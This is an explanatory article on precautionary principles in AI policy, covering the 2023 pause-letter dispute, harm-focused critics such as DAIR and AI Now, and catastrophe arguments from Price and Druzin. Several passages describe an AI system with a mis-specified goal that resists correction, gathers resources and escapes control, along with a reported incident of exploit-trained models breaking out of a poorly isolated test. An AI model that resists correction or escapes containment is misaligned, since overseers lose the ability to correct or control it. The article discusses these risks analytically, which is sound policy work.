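# Precaution as argued by critics of present-day AI harms

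## What a precautionary principle says, and the 2023 dispute over pausing AI

A precautionary principle is a rule that permits or requires action against a serious possible harm before scientists have established that harm. The idea comes from environmental law. *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle* (Turner and Hartzell, 2004) dates the principle's first major appearance in an international treaty to 1987, when the countries around the North Sea adopted a version of it to guide the regulation of pollutants. Governments and campaigners have since applied it to climate change, genetically modified crops and, more recently, artificial intelligence.

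Much of the argument about AI goes back to *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale technological dangers. Its signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. If the laboratories refused, governments should impose a moratorium. The signatories wanted developers to build powerful systems only with well-founded confidence in their safety, and said this confidence should "increase with the magnitude of a system's potential effects". Their first footnote cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues on the risks of large language models. Within days Bender, Gebru and their co-author Margaret Mitchell objected, as did Shiri Dori-Hacohen, another researcher cited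 in the letter. "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have," Mitchell said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, replied that a citation implied an author's support for one sentence, not for the whole letter. DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots on the "AI pause" letter* asked regulators to concentrate on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, by Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), points out that no pause followed.

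Both sides of this dispute want someone to restrain AI companies before the harm is fully proven. Harm-focused critics, such as Gebru and her colleagues, want AI policy to start from what the technology does to people now. Catastrophe-focused advocates want restraint because future systems might cause mass death or escape human control. The critics may hold a rival precautionary principle, or they may hold the same one but ask for better evidence before applying it. Breaking a precautionary principle into its parts helps show which is the case.

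### Damage, evidence and remedy

The philosopher Neil Manson argued in 2002 that every version of the principle has the same three parts, and Turner and Hartzell built on his analysis. The first part is a kind of damage that an activity might do. The second is a threshold for how strong the evidence of that damage must be before the principle requires action. The third is a remedy, ranging from research into alternatives to an outright ban. Together they form a rule: if an activity might cause damage of kind D, and the evidence for this reaches level E, then apply remedy R.

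The usual example is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992), which covers "serious or irreversible damage" to the environment. It applies even without "full scientific certainty", but does not specify how much evidence is needed. It calls for "cost-effective measures", and states need apply the approach only "according to their capabilities". The wording is also weak because it rules out only one argument for delay, that the science is unfinished. Turner and Hartzell observe that someone who takes no precautions still conforms to this formulation if they justify their inaction on other grounds.

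Suppose a new pesticide may be killing bees. Under the Rio wording, a regulator would first have to judge that the loss of bees was serious or irreversible. If any harm is enough, the rule covers many more products, perhaps even garden weedkiller. The rule can also require more or less evidence, and the less it requires, the sooner it takes effect. A regulator might wait for field trials in several countries, or act on one laboratory study or a chemist's hunch.

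Remedies differ just as much. The regulator could ban the pesticide, make the harm less likely (for example, by forbidding farmers to spray while crops are in flower), or allow spraying and limit the losses. It could also make the manufacturer set money aside for beekeepers. Turner and Hartzell count even this as a possible precaution, since a company can set up the fund before any bees die. A principle that requires a ban is stronger than one that a compensation fund would satisfy.

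The best-known strong version dates from 1998, when about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists met at the Wingspread conference in the United States to define the principle. They dropped Rio's reference to cost-effectiveness and its limit to serious or irreversible damage, so that any threat of harm to human health or the environment counts. They also wrote that precautionary measures "should be taken", whereas the governments at Rio had only ruled out an excuse for doing nothing. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* treats this last change as the main difference in strength between the two versions. Turner and Hartzell object that the passive verb leaves open who must take the measures and who must pay for them.

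A precautionary principle can be too strong. Manson described a "catastrophe principle", under which the mere possibility of a catastrophe, with no evidence about its likelihood, is enough to require the remedy. His objection resembles a familiar one to Pascal's wager, the argument that the bare possibility of eternal punishment is reason enough to believe in God. For all anyone knows, there is a god who punishes people for believing on such grounds. Likewise, the precaution might itself lead to catastrophe, so the rule both requires and forbids it. The philosopher Daniel Steel therefore requires that a version of the precautionary principle never recommend against a precaution it also recommends.

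Demanding more evidence removes the contradiction. But Turner and Hartzell point out that if the evidence threshold is high enough, the principle stops applying under scientific uncertainty, which is the situation people wanted it for. A usable version needs a threshold between these extremes, and lawyers and philosophers have proposed various tests of plausibility for setting it.

### The burden of proof and the two errors

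The evidence threshold sets how much evidence a decision needs. The burden of proof determines whether the party that wants to deploy something or the party that wants to stop it must supply that evidence. The Wingspread participants put the burden on the proponent of an activity. The proponent then has to show safety to some standard, whereas previously those opposing the activity had to show harm to some standard. Opponents of the principle have taken this to mean that a company must prove its product absolutely safe, which nobody can do, and have concluded that progress would halt. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this reading a misconception.

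A lawmaker can change who bears the burden of proof without changing how much proof is required, and vice versa. A company that bears the burden but can meet it with a two-page form may have an easier time than one whose opponents bear the burden but need only one good study.

Who bears the burden of proof also affects how much is learned about a product's risks. The legal scholar Alessandra Arcuri has argued that a firm that must demonstrate safety has a reason to investigate its product, whereas a firm whose product is presumed safe until shown otherwise may prefer not to investigate. In her view, the two sides could share the burden, with those who want regulation bringing some evidence of a serious or irreversible threat and the product's proponents having to provide certain information to get approval.

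Whoever supplies the evidence, a regulator can make two kinds of mistake: restricting something harmless (a false positive) or allowing something harmful (a false negative). The losses from these mistakes are called error costs. With the same evidence, a regulator that guards more closely against one error will make more of the other, just as an antivirus program that catches every virus will also block some harmless files. Scientists usually guard against false positives, because a false claim accepted as knowledge can mislead later work. A regulator that does the same may wait too long. By the time researchers had established the connection between asbestos and lung disease, it was often too late to prevent severe damage. Cases like this are a large part of why people wanted a precautionary principle.

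John Harris and Søren Holm objected in 2002 that anyone who systematically gives extra weight to evidence of danger will end up with a distorted picture of the world. That is a fair worry about beliefs, but it has less force against a rule for acting while the evidence is incomplete. Toxicologists, for instance, commonly divide the dose that animals tolerate by 100 to get an acceptable dose for humans. The factor is a margin of safety, which they can use without believing that humans are a hundred times more sensitive than rats, and can replace when they have better data.

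### Prevention and precaution

Environmental lawyers distinguish prevention from precaution, which everyday English treats as the same thing. Prevention is action against a harm whose cause and likelihood people already know. *The Precautionary Principle*, a briefing from IISD, a Canadian institute for sustainable development, gives the example of setting car emission standards to reduce known effects on air quality. Precaution is for harms about which the science is not yet settled. The economists Christian Gollier and Nicolas Treich, whom the OECD quotes, describe prevention as managing a risk and precaution as managing the wait for better scientific information.

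Druzin and colleagues, who are legal scholars, describe three states of evidence about a technology. Scientists may agree that a risk exists, accept that it is possible without knowing how likely it is, or disagree about whether it exists at all. Druzin and colleagues place human extinction through AI in the third state. Harms move between these states as research proceeds. Asbestos, for example, was suspected of being dangerous before it was known to kill. Even a known harm can involve uncertainty, since a regulator may be sure that exhaust fumes damage lungs but unsure how much damage a given concentration does. International law has also brought precaution and prevention closer together. According to a commentary on Völkerrechtsblog, the International Court of Justice's July 2025 opinion on climate change treated the precautionary approach as part of the general duty to prevent significant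 environmental harm.

The distinction matters for AI because critics point to both documented and anticipated harms. Many of the harms they cite have been recorded by a court, an audit or a study, or in an identifiable case, and stopping more of the same looks like prevention. But a critic who says that a system not yet on sale will injure people in a similar way is anticipating a harm, even if the mechanism is well understood, and restricting the system on that basis is closer to precaution.

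### When a precaution is worth its cost

None of this yet shows how likely a harm has to be. For the simplest case a short calculation gives an answer. Suppose that without any precaution a harm of size H occurs with probability p. The expected loss is then p × H. A precaution that costs C and averts the harm completely replaces that gamble with a certain loss of C. It is worth taking when C is smaller than p × H, or in other words when p is greater than C/H. This break-even probability is the decision threshold:

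p* = C/H

With C = 1 and H = 100, the threshold is 1/100, or 1%. If the harm has a 2% chance of occurring, the expected loss is 2, which is more than the precaution's cost of 1, so the precaution is worth taking. If the chance is 0.5%, the expected loss is only 0.5, and the precaution is not worth taking.

Comparing the losses from each error gives the same result. Taking the precaution against something harmless loses 1. Failing to take it against something harmful loses 100 instead of 1, an extra loss of 99. Because the second error is 99 times as bad as the first, it makes sense to act even if the odds are nearly 99 to 1 that the thing is harmless.

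The threshold p* depends on the precaution's effectiveness, its cost and the size of the harm. If the precaution works only half the time, p* doubles to 2%. If it costs 50, p* rises to 50%, so the precaution is justified only if the harm is more likely than not. If the harm is 10,000 and the precaution still costs 1, p* falls to one in ten thousand. As H grows without limit, p* approaches zero, and the rule becomes very similar to Manson's catastrophe principle. Stefánsson (2018), in *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, proved impossibility results for two plausible ways of turning the principle into a decision rule. These results illustrate how hard it is to make the principle consistent with any trade-off between catastrophic risks and ordinary goods.

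The decision threshold differs from the evidence threshold. An insurer with millions of records and a man in a pub may both put the chance of some accident at 2%. The two estimates count equally in the formula, but not under a precautionary principle with a demanding evidence threshold. Two people can also accept the formula and still disagree about whether to act, because they disagree about p, how bad the harm would be, or how burdensome the precaution would be.

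Often nobody has a trustworthy value for p. If the experts' estimates run from 0.1% to 5%, a threshold of 1% doesn't settle the decision. Decision theorists have rules that need no probabilities, but these can lead to different choices. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson illustrated this with a lake that seems to be dying. Adding iron acetate may save it, but will do some harm to the animals that drink there. The death of the lake counts as −12 and the harm to the animals as −5, and there are three scientific opinions about what will happen.

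| | The treatment saves the lake | The lake recovers anyway | The lake dies anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add iron acetate | −5 | −5 | −17 |
| Do nothing | −12 | 0 | −12 |

The maximin rule is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Here that means doing nothing, since −12 is better than −17. The minimax regret rule is to choose the option that, at worst, falls least short of the best choice in the same circumstances. Adding the chemical can fall short by at most 5 and doing nothing by as much as 7, so under this rule the choice is to add it. Each rule has defenders who regard it as the precautionary one.

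The formula also adds up costs and harms as though they all fell on one person. In the half-percent case, suppose the precaution would cost a factory 1, while the harm of 100 would fall on the people next door. The formula implies that the factory should go without the precaution. The neighbours then bear an expected loss of 0.5 so that the factory can save 1, and they get nothing for it.

For this sort of reason, some philosophers defend precaution by arguing that people may have a right not to be endangered without their consent, whatever the total harms and benefits. Compensation might satisfy some of the neighbours, but others would object that nobody had asked them, and a lower estimate of p would not answer that objection.

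## The critics' case: real harms, responsible builders and the burden of proof

The Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) published the critics' reply to the pause letter on 31 March 2023, three days after the letter. Gebru founded the institute after losing her job at Google in a dispute over the Stochastic Parrots paper. She wrote the reply with Bender, Mitchell and Angelina McMillan-Major, the paper's other listed authors. The reply is about a page long, but it contains much of what harm-focused critics have argued since.

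### The DAIR statement

Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) did not reject the whole letter. They agreed with several of its recommendations, such as watermarks that help people tell real media from synthetic, and noted that they had proposed the same things in 2021. Their complaint was that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these proposals, in the English wording given by Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. The letter, they wrote, dealt with none of the harms that AI systems were already causing. They listed three:

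- Companies exploit workers and steal data on a massive scale to make products that profit a handful of firms.
- Synthetic media is spreading rapidly, which reproduces systems of oppression and endangers the information ecosystem.
- Power is collecting in the hands of a few people, which makes social inequality worse.

Some of these harms are easier to check than others. A court can examine a moderator's payslip or a copied book. Damage to an "information ecosystem" is harder to establish, and in March 2023, four months after the release of ChatGPT, it was partly a forecast. Concentrated power does most of its harm later, through what the people who hold it do with it. So this short list of present harms includes some anticipated ones.

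The charge of hype is largely about responsibility. Gebru and colleagues argued that describing an automated system as a mind leads people to believe a sentient being is behind the text, trust the output too readily, and credit the system with choices its makers made. Suppose a benefits office installs a chatbot that wrongly tells a woman she cannot claim. If everyone says the AI made a mistake, she has nobody to complain to, but if they treat the chatbot as a product, she can complain to the company that sold it or the office that bought it. Gebru and colleagues concluded that accountability lies with the builders, not the systems they build.

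An essay in Scientific American went further and described many publications about AI as based on junk science. OpenAI had reported that its systems could solve problems that were not in their training data, but outsiders could not test this because the company would not share or even describe the data. Models have become far more capable since then, so the doubts about their abilities are much less convincing now. The complaint about secrecy still holds, since outsiders need access to check a strong system just as much as a weak one.

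Gebru and colleagues blamed longtermism for the letter's emphasis. Longtermism is the view that present decisions should give great weight to effects on the far future. They called it a dangerous ideology and associated the Future of Life Institute with it. Mitchell told Reuters that the letter's priorities benefited the institute's supporters. The Musk Foundation was the institute's largest listed donor in 2021, with about €3.5 million, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*. Such interests are a reason to read the letter carefully, but its arguments could still be good.

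The four researchers wanted regulation instead of a pause. They argued that people should always be able to tell when they are looking at synthetic media, and that the organisations that build these systems should have to document and disclose their training data and model architectures (roughly, how a model's parts are arranged). Gebru's interest in documentation comes from her experience as a circuit designer, which she told The Markup she drew on for her paper *Datasheets for Datasets*. Component makers normally supply a datasheet listing the conditions under which a part works, so an engineer can see in advance whether it will fail in a hot engine.

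Gebru and colleagues also placed the onus of making tools that are safe to use on the companies that build and deploy generative systems. They explained that builders should be accountable for what their products output, which a court can enforce after somebody has been harmed. The prospect of paying for harm gives a company a reason to be careful, but it does not require the company to show that its product is safe before deployment. The statement about onus could imply such a requirement only if taken alone.

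The two sides held similar views on who should decide. The letter's signatories wrote that such decisions "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders", as reproduced in Daily Nous' *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* (2023). Gebru and colleagues agreed, but they did not want to leave the decisions to academics with financial ties to Silicon Valley either. They wanted the people AI affects most to have a say, including migrants who face digital border walls, artists whose work companies take, and workers who develop post-traumatic stress from filtering the output of generative systems. Five weeks later, sixteen women and nonbinary experts, many from the Global South, asked journalists and policymakers to consult such communities, as Free Press' *Digital-Justice and Human-Rights Experts from Across the Globe Raise Concerns* (2023) reported.

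Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal and a co-founder of the AI Now Institute, made a moral argument for this demand in an interview excerpted in *Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism*. She said that low-wage workers, Black people, women and disabled people are among those already at risk. In her view, policymakers who wait for a threat that also reaches the most privileged person in the world imply that the threats to everyone else do not matter until then. Advocates of precaution make much the same complaint about regulators who wait for more proof, but Whittaker thinks there is already enough.

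Gebru encountered the opposite view in 2015. In *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)*, a November podcast by Duran (2026), she recalled asking Elon Musk why he worried about AI when climate change was surely the existential risk. He answered that climate change would not kill every human, whereas AI could. They disagreed partly about evidence, but also about whether a harm must threaten everyone to take priority.

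The DAIR statement does not call for a ban, a licence or a moratorium, or for impact assessments, which are structured pre-deployment studies of whom a system may harm and what its makers will do about it. Gebru and colleagues did not specify how much evidence of harm should trigger restraint. As written, the pause letter was more precautionary, because its signatories wanted well-founded confidence before anyone developed a more powerful system.

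### What the allied groups added

Other organisations soon took up the statement. *AI Harms Are Already Here*, from the New York research institute Data & Society, referred readers to DAIR's list on 3 April 2023 and called for government regulation grounded in people's rights. It proposed starting with the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, five principles that the White House science office had released in October 2022, and giving the Blueprint real enforcement power. It did not mention impact assessments, although the Blueprint recommends them.

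Data & Society objected that the pause left the industry to assess the risks of its own products and set its own benchmarks. This objection is only partly fair, since the signatories also wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. But a moratorium would not have settled who would judge the results after the six months.

In June members of the Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT) issued a statement of their own. VentureBeat contrasted its focus on current harms with the statement on extinction that leading researchers and company heads had signed a few weeks earlier. The FAccT scholars wrote that their research had "long anticipated harmful impacts" and had shown how to design, audit or resist AI systems. They asked policymakers to use these tools but did not single one out, and they too left out impact assessments. Acting on their research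 when it first came out would in some cases have been precaution, because the harm was not yet on record. More than 250 people signed, including Gebru and Haydn Belfield of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, so the two camps overlapped from the beginning.

Mitchell (2024) later went further than the DAIR statement in *Oversight of AI*, her written testimony to a US Senate committee. She treated foresight and due diligence as gaps in how the industry develops AI, and her policy ideas included required testing and documentation.

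### Zero Trust AI Governance

Three American groups, Accountable Tech, the AI Now Institute and the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), published the most detailed programme, *Zero Trust AI Governance*, in August 2023. The name comes from computer security, where a "zero trust" network checks every user and device, including those already inside it. Ben Winters of EPIC told CyberScoop that the groups wanted to reverse the assumption that companies can regulate themselves.

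Their first principle was to enforce existing laws vigorously. They argued that industry leaders were delaying accountability by talking about extinction and asking Congress for a new agency. Discrimination, consumer and competition law, they said, already applied to AI. The Federal Trade Commission, for example, had made companies delete algorithms trained on improperly obtained data.

The second principle is to have simple, bright-line rules. The groups distrusted regimes that rely mainly on audits, especially audits by a company or its own contractors, because they thought these strengthen the largest firms and weaken regulators. They would prohibit five practices outright:

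- emotion recognition, or any use of biometrics to infer psychological states
- predictive policing
- remote biometric identification, including facial recognition in public spaces
- social scoring
- fully automated hiring, firing and management of workers

They also wanted a ban on surveillance advertising, strict limits on the collection of sensitive data, and a rule barring the dominant cloud providers from owning large commercial AI businesses. For generative AI, they also proposed banning uses such as sharing sexual deepfakes without consent and deceiving people to keep them from voting.

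The three groups hold that the five uses they would prohibit are themselves incompatible with human rights, so a vendor could not win an exemption by showing that its emotion detector was unusually accurate. Insofar as the practice itself is wrong, there is no uncertainty that calls for precaution. Their third principle addresses uncertainty about every other system, and would require companies to prove at each phase of a system's life that it is not harmful.

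They explained the third principle by comparing AI with medicines. A drug company screens thousands of compounds, tests a few promising ones on animals and then asks the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for permission to test them on people. After three phases of clinical trials it applies to sell the drug, and reviewers judge whether it is safe and effective for its intended use. About one in ten drugs that enter trials is approved. The company must then label the drug, monitor it on the market and apply again before making significant changes. It is liable for harm caused by neglecting these duties, but not for a doctor's negligence or a patient's misuse.

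The groups described this system as a helpful guidepost, "not necessarily a call for a new 'FDA for AI'", and said that AI governance must move faster and be more elastic. The tests would also have to vary, because a tool that looks for early signs of disease, a system that screens job applicants and a general-purpose language model can all do serious harm in very different ways. A drug is meant for particular conditions, whereas a language model's users decide what to do with it after its release.

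Before deployment, a company would have to show that its system complies with the law and works as advertised. It would also have to document how it looked for reasonably foreseeable harms and how it plans to reduce them where possible. Regulators could demand more tests or changes before approval, and a public version of the documents would go into a federal database. After deployment, the company would have to provide annual impact assessments on civil rights and data privacy, with audits by independent parties who have full access to the data. Impact assessments usually come earlier, but these would monitor a system already in use.

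| | Gebru and colleagues | Data & Society | FAccT | AI Now Institute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Training data and architectures | No specific demand | No specific demand | Public documentation of each system |
| Burden on companies | Make safe tools and answer for their outputs | No specific demand, but no self-regulation | No specific demand | Prove systems are not harmful |
| Impact assessments | No | Only through the Blueprint | No | Yearly, after deployment |
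| Audits | No | No | One tool among several | Independent, alongside the assessments |
| Bans on certain uses | No | No | No | Yes |

The AI Now Institute has elsewhere warned against treating audits, impact assessments and access to company data as the main remedy for AI's harms. It argues that audits risk entrenching the industry's power and distracting from structural change. This helps explain why the programme uses assessments to supplement prohibitions and prior approval.

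### Proving that a system is not harmful

The third principle is a strong precautionary rule. The Wingspread participants also put the burden of proof on the proponent of an activity, but their rule applies only when the activity raises a threat of harm. The three groups would require proof for any large AI model or automated decision system, whether or not anyone has identified a threat from it. They also left out Rio's condition that measures be cost-effective. Jesse Lehrich, a co-founder of Accountable Tech, appealed to anticipated harm when he argued that governments must move swiftly because these opaque systems could have monumental effects on society.

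Like the Wingspread rule, this burden of proof faces the objection that nobody can prove a negative. The best reply is that the detailed requirements are more modest than the slogan. Showing that a hiring tool works as advertised, or that its makers checked for discrimination in a specified way, is a finite task. The FDA does not require drugs to be harmless either. As the three groups describe it, a drug company must test for foreseeable risks and ensure that the benefits outweigh them. For AI, they wrote that serious potential harms "must be provably accounted for", which a company can do without showing that no harm will ever occur.

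Testing can put an upper limit on a tool's error rate, but it cannot show that the rate is zero. Suppose a company tries its hiring tool on n cases and finds no serious error. If the true error rate is p, the chance of n clean results in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. After 3,000 clean cases, then, the company can say with 95% confidence that serious errors occur in fewer than about one case in 1,000. A regulator can decide what rate is tolerable and require enough tests to show that the tool stays below it. The calculation assumes that the test cases are independent and resemble the ones the tool will handle in use. A company can reasonably aim to meet those conditions for a tool that sorts job applications, but they are much harder to meet for a chatbot that people may consult about anything.

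The reply depends heavily on what "reasonably foreseeable" means. If regulators count only harms that similar systems have already caused, the rule is close to prevention. If they count any harm for which an engineer can describe a plausible mechanism, it is precaution with a low evidence threshold, and loss of human control over AI might qualify. The three groups did not say which meaning they intended. They even cited the industry's own warnings, arguing that because the makers of advanced AI attribute existential risk to it, blind trust in those companies is not an option.

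They also did not estimate the losses the rule would cause. If a tool for detecting early disease works, some patients will be diagnosed too late each month it waits for approval. Moving the burden of proof to the company does not remove this loss. The loss may still be worth accepting, particularly for systems that decide who gets a job or a home, but the case for the rule has to include both the harm from allowing bad systems and the harm from delaying good ones.

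### Gebru's restatement in 2026

By autumn 2026 the companies themselves were talking about catastrophe. On 29 September President Trump and technology executives, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Greg Brockman of OpenAI, signed voluntary safety standards at the White House, as Goodman (2026) reported in *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs*. Gebru saw this as confirmation of her argument. In Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), she said executives were advertising faulty products as "all-knowing, superpowerful, superintelligent" and lobbying for self-regulation to escape liability under existing laws. She called the result regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the officials who are supposed to regulate it.

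Gebru gave her fullest account in an interview with the Shanghai news site 澎湃新闻 (The Paper), *专访｜“随机鹦鹉”论文作者、谷歌前AI伦理负责人格布鲁* (2026). Asked about the Hugging Face hacking incident, which many people had taken as a case of powerful AI escaping control, she replied that OpenAI's researchers had trained models to exploit security flaws and then tested them without properly isolating them from the internet. She said the models did what their training had prepared them to do, and that people should be asking why the testers had not secured the environment. She is right that OpenAI is responsible. But this does not show that the models were weak, and careless isolation is more dangerous when a model is good at breaking out.

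The interviewer also described a near miss at sea, in which an AI system led a US military patrol to mistake an ordinary merchant ship for one carrying nuclear material. The crew were preparing to intercept it when an officer discovered that the report was AI-generated and wrong. Gebru said that a company should answer for misleading marketing or for pushing an error-prone product into unsuitable uses, and that users should answer for acting on intelligence they had not verified. More fundamentally, she said, such systems should not be used in military decisions without thorough validation. She was arguing for a rule that applies before harm occurs, and her example was a war that might have happened but did not. Robert Sparrow's argument in Jacobin's *The Killer AI Robots Are Already Here* (2026) does not rely on a hypothetical, because it concerns AI weapons that already kill people.

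Gebru also sees the false report as a perfect example of a stochastic parrot, a system that produces fluent text without understanding it. She argues that nothing companies have added since GPT-3 has changed this underlying mechanism. One serious error is weak evidence for such a general claim, given how much more the models can now do. But her case for testing doesn't depend on that claim, because people have reason to test even a capable system before relying on it in a conflict.

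When asked which real problems the talk of catastrophe was hiding, Gebru named the effects of data centres on the environment and water, errors in products that should never have been released, the theft of writers' and artists' work, and addictive and frightening effects on children. Only the theft of work clearly matches the three harms of March 2023, so a sceptic could object that the list of "real harms" shifts to suit the argument. Some of the change is smaller than it looks. Stochastic Parrots already dealt with environmental harm, and Gebru was still stressing bias and inequality in August, as a summary of Democracy Now!'s *Deep Unlearning* (2026) shows. A list of present harms should also change as products reach new users. The objection still identifies a weakness, because Gebru did not say, in 2023 or in this interview, what evidence would take a harm off the list. Without that,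 it is hard to tell when a concern has turned out to be unfounded.

She told 澎湃新闻 that she favours allowing time for full testing, but a pause is still not her preferred remedy. In her view, people who talk of "slowing AI" assume there is only one road and that the only choice is how fast to travel it. She would like small organisations around the world to build small models for particular tasks. She also doubts that outside evaluators will restrain the large companies. She said that METR, a group that had assessed the danger of models escaping control, takes money from funders who also invest in those companies. She would rather have experienced cybersecurity experts inspect the companies' safety practices.

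Gebru sets a high standard for evidence of catastrophe. When the interviewer mentioned researchers who had left the leading laboratories and warned that models were improving themselves, she answered that she gives no credence to anything people from these companies say. She wants them to publish papers, release their data and code, and let other academics check the claims. Stochastic Parrots, which she co-wrote, went through peer review, so she has asked something similar of herself. But a departing employee usually cannot release a company's data or code because of the same secrecy that Gebru wants regulators to end.

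## Two opposing positions: precaution against catastrophe, and no special precaution

Harm-focused critics who want to restrain a company can usually point to someone it has already hurt. People who fear that AI could end or cripple civilisation have no such evidence, and they argue that waiting for it would mean acting too late. Small island states made a similar argument about climate change in 1991, when the science was less certain than it is now. Vanuatu's ambassador told the negotiators, "The proof, we fear, will kill us," a line that Druzin and colleagues quote in their case for regulating AI.

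Other writers think AI needs no special precaution. They would allow companies to deploy it, and would have governments rely mostly on existing law and write new rules for particular problems as they appear.

### The argument from catastrophe

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, describe two main ways AI might cause human extinction. (Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter.) One is that people might misuse it, for instance to design a biological weapon. In 2022 researchers showed that a system built to find medicines could generate thousands of possible chemical weapons, some potentially deadlier than any known.

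The other danger is that an AI system escapes human control. People find it hard to specify exactly what they want, so a powerful system may end up with a goal that is slightly wrong. Whatever the goal, the system is more likely to reach it if it keeps running, gains resources and stops anyone from changing the goal. It may therefore resist its makers' attempts to correct it. If it has also become much better than people at planning and persuasion, perhaps by improving itself, its makers may fail. Druzin and colleagues have a sudden loss of control in mind when they warn that humanity may get only one chance, though some writers describe a slower catastrophe that builds from many smaller harms.

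Advocates of precaution cannot document a catastrophe before it happens, but regulators can reasonably ask them for evidence about the steps that would lead to it. For example, researchers can test in a laboratory whether a model helps with weapon design or resists attempts to switch it off.

### Price's low bar

Huw Price, a philosopher and former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, thinks that people who dismiss fears of an AI catastrophe overlook a basic rule of safety: the worse a possible disaster would be, the less likely it has to be before people should take it seriously. He made this argument in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), responding to the editors of *Nature*, who had called for an end to talk of an AI doomsday.

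Price borrows an illustration from the philosopher Heather Douglas. A hospital emergency department treats many people for suspected heart attacks that turn out to be something else, because sending a real case home could be fatal. A criminal court acquits some guilty people to avoid convicting innocent ones. In both places, one conclusion needs much stronger evidence than the other. Price thinks dismissing an existential risk should likewise take far more evidence than investigating it.

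His main example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the seals in the booster rockets, had warned six months earlier that the seals might fail. The day before the launch, with freezing weather forecast, they argued for hours for a delay. Their managers agreed at first, then gave way when NASA officials objected. NASA's managers said they aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, but engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman surveyed put the risk at about 1 in 100. Price accepts that the AI case is less clear-cut. Thiokol's engineers had designed the part they were worried about, whereas the researchers warning about AI in 2023 were talking about systems that nobody had built.

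Price suggests a standard for AI based on commercial aviation. Airlines make about 100,000 flights a day and have perhaps three serious accidents a year, or roughly one per 10 million flights. He offers this rate as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI that could wipe out humanity. It is crude partly because he does not specify what corresponds to a flight. Applying the limit to each new model would allow much more total risk than applying it to the whole development of AI.

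Suppose that in the decision threshold, p* = C/H, H is the death of all 8 billion people alive and C is also measured in lives. At a probability of 1 in 10 million, the expected loss is 800 lives, so a precaution that removes the risk is worth taking if it would lead to fewer than 800 deaths. A programme of safety inspections might well meet that condition, but a long ban on advanced AI might not, since it could also delay new medicines. If the ban led to 80 million deaths, p* would be 80 million divided by 8 billion, or 1%. Including future generations in H, as longtermists do, would lower this threshold.

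One can take a very unlikely catastrophe seriously and still reasonably reject an expensive remedy for it. Price concludes only that policymakers should deal with both present and long-term risks, and he takes no side on how likely the catastrophe is. Druzin and colleagues cite a 2022 survey in which over a third of the AI researchers said that AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. These answers don't show how probable such a catastrophe is, but they do make a confident dismissal harder to defend.

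### Causes in common

Brauner and Chan, two researchers who had helped draft the May 2023 statement on extinction and collect signatures for it, answered their critics in TIME that August. Their article, *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (2023), argued that present harms and a future catastrophe have some of the same causes.

One cause is that developers do not know how to make a system reliably do what they intend. For example, a health system that was supposed to allocate care according to need used an algorithm that measured need by past spending. Hospitals had spent less on Black patients, so the algorithm discriminated against them. Another cause is the pressure to deploy systems without enough checks. The Dutch tax authority used AI risk profiles in the name of efficiency, wrongly accused tens of thousands of families of fraud, and pushed them into poverty by demanding large repayments.

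Brauner and Chan proposed four measures to deal with these causes:

- public oversight of the computing power and data that companies use to build AI
- independent audits, backed by a standards body
- human oversight of critical decisions, and no use of AI in very risky applications such as autonomous weapons
- more money for safety and for research on AI's social effects

The hospital algorithm supports the first step in the argument about losing control, because it shows how easily a badly chosen goal does harm. It does not support the later steps, since the algorithm never resisted correction. In the Dutch case, the main problem was that officials trusted a system too much and were not held accountable soon enough. Shared causes are a good reason for shared remedies, such as an audit that looks both for racial bias and for signs that a model could copy itself without permission, but they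 are much weaker evidence about how likely extinction is.

### A duty under international law

Druzin, who also signed the extinction statement, and colleagues argue that international law already obliges states to regulate AI against this risk. In their view, the precautionary principle has spread from environmental law to public health and dangerous technologies and become a general principle of international law. They argue that the alarm among AI experts is enough to establish a threat of serious or irreversible damage, and that scientific disagreement is no excuse for delay. They also argue that the right to life obliges states to protect people from grave but uncertain threats. Relying on human rights has the advantage that tribunals already exist to hear complaints. In 2009 the European Court of Human Rights cited the precautionary principle when it ruled against Romania for failing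 to properly assess certain industrial risks and inform the public.

Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that legal authorities are divided on precaution. In 2006 a World Trade Organization panel found that no international court had authoritatively recognised it as a principle of general international law. In 2010 the International Court of Justice declined to read a precautionary approach as reversing the burden of proof. In 2011 the seabed chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea treated precaution as part of a state's duty of due diligence. Druzin and colleagues still want to reverse the burden of proof for AI, because developers hold most of the information about what their systems might do.

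These rulings give more support to a duty to investigate a serious threat than to a duty to stop companies from training powerful models. States that want to act have a stronger legal position. In a dispute over asbestos, the WTO's Appellate Body ruled that a government protecting health may rely in good faith on a respected minority of scientists. A government that restricted AI could try the same defence without showing that most experts shared its fears.

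### Keeping an evidence floor

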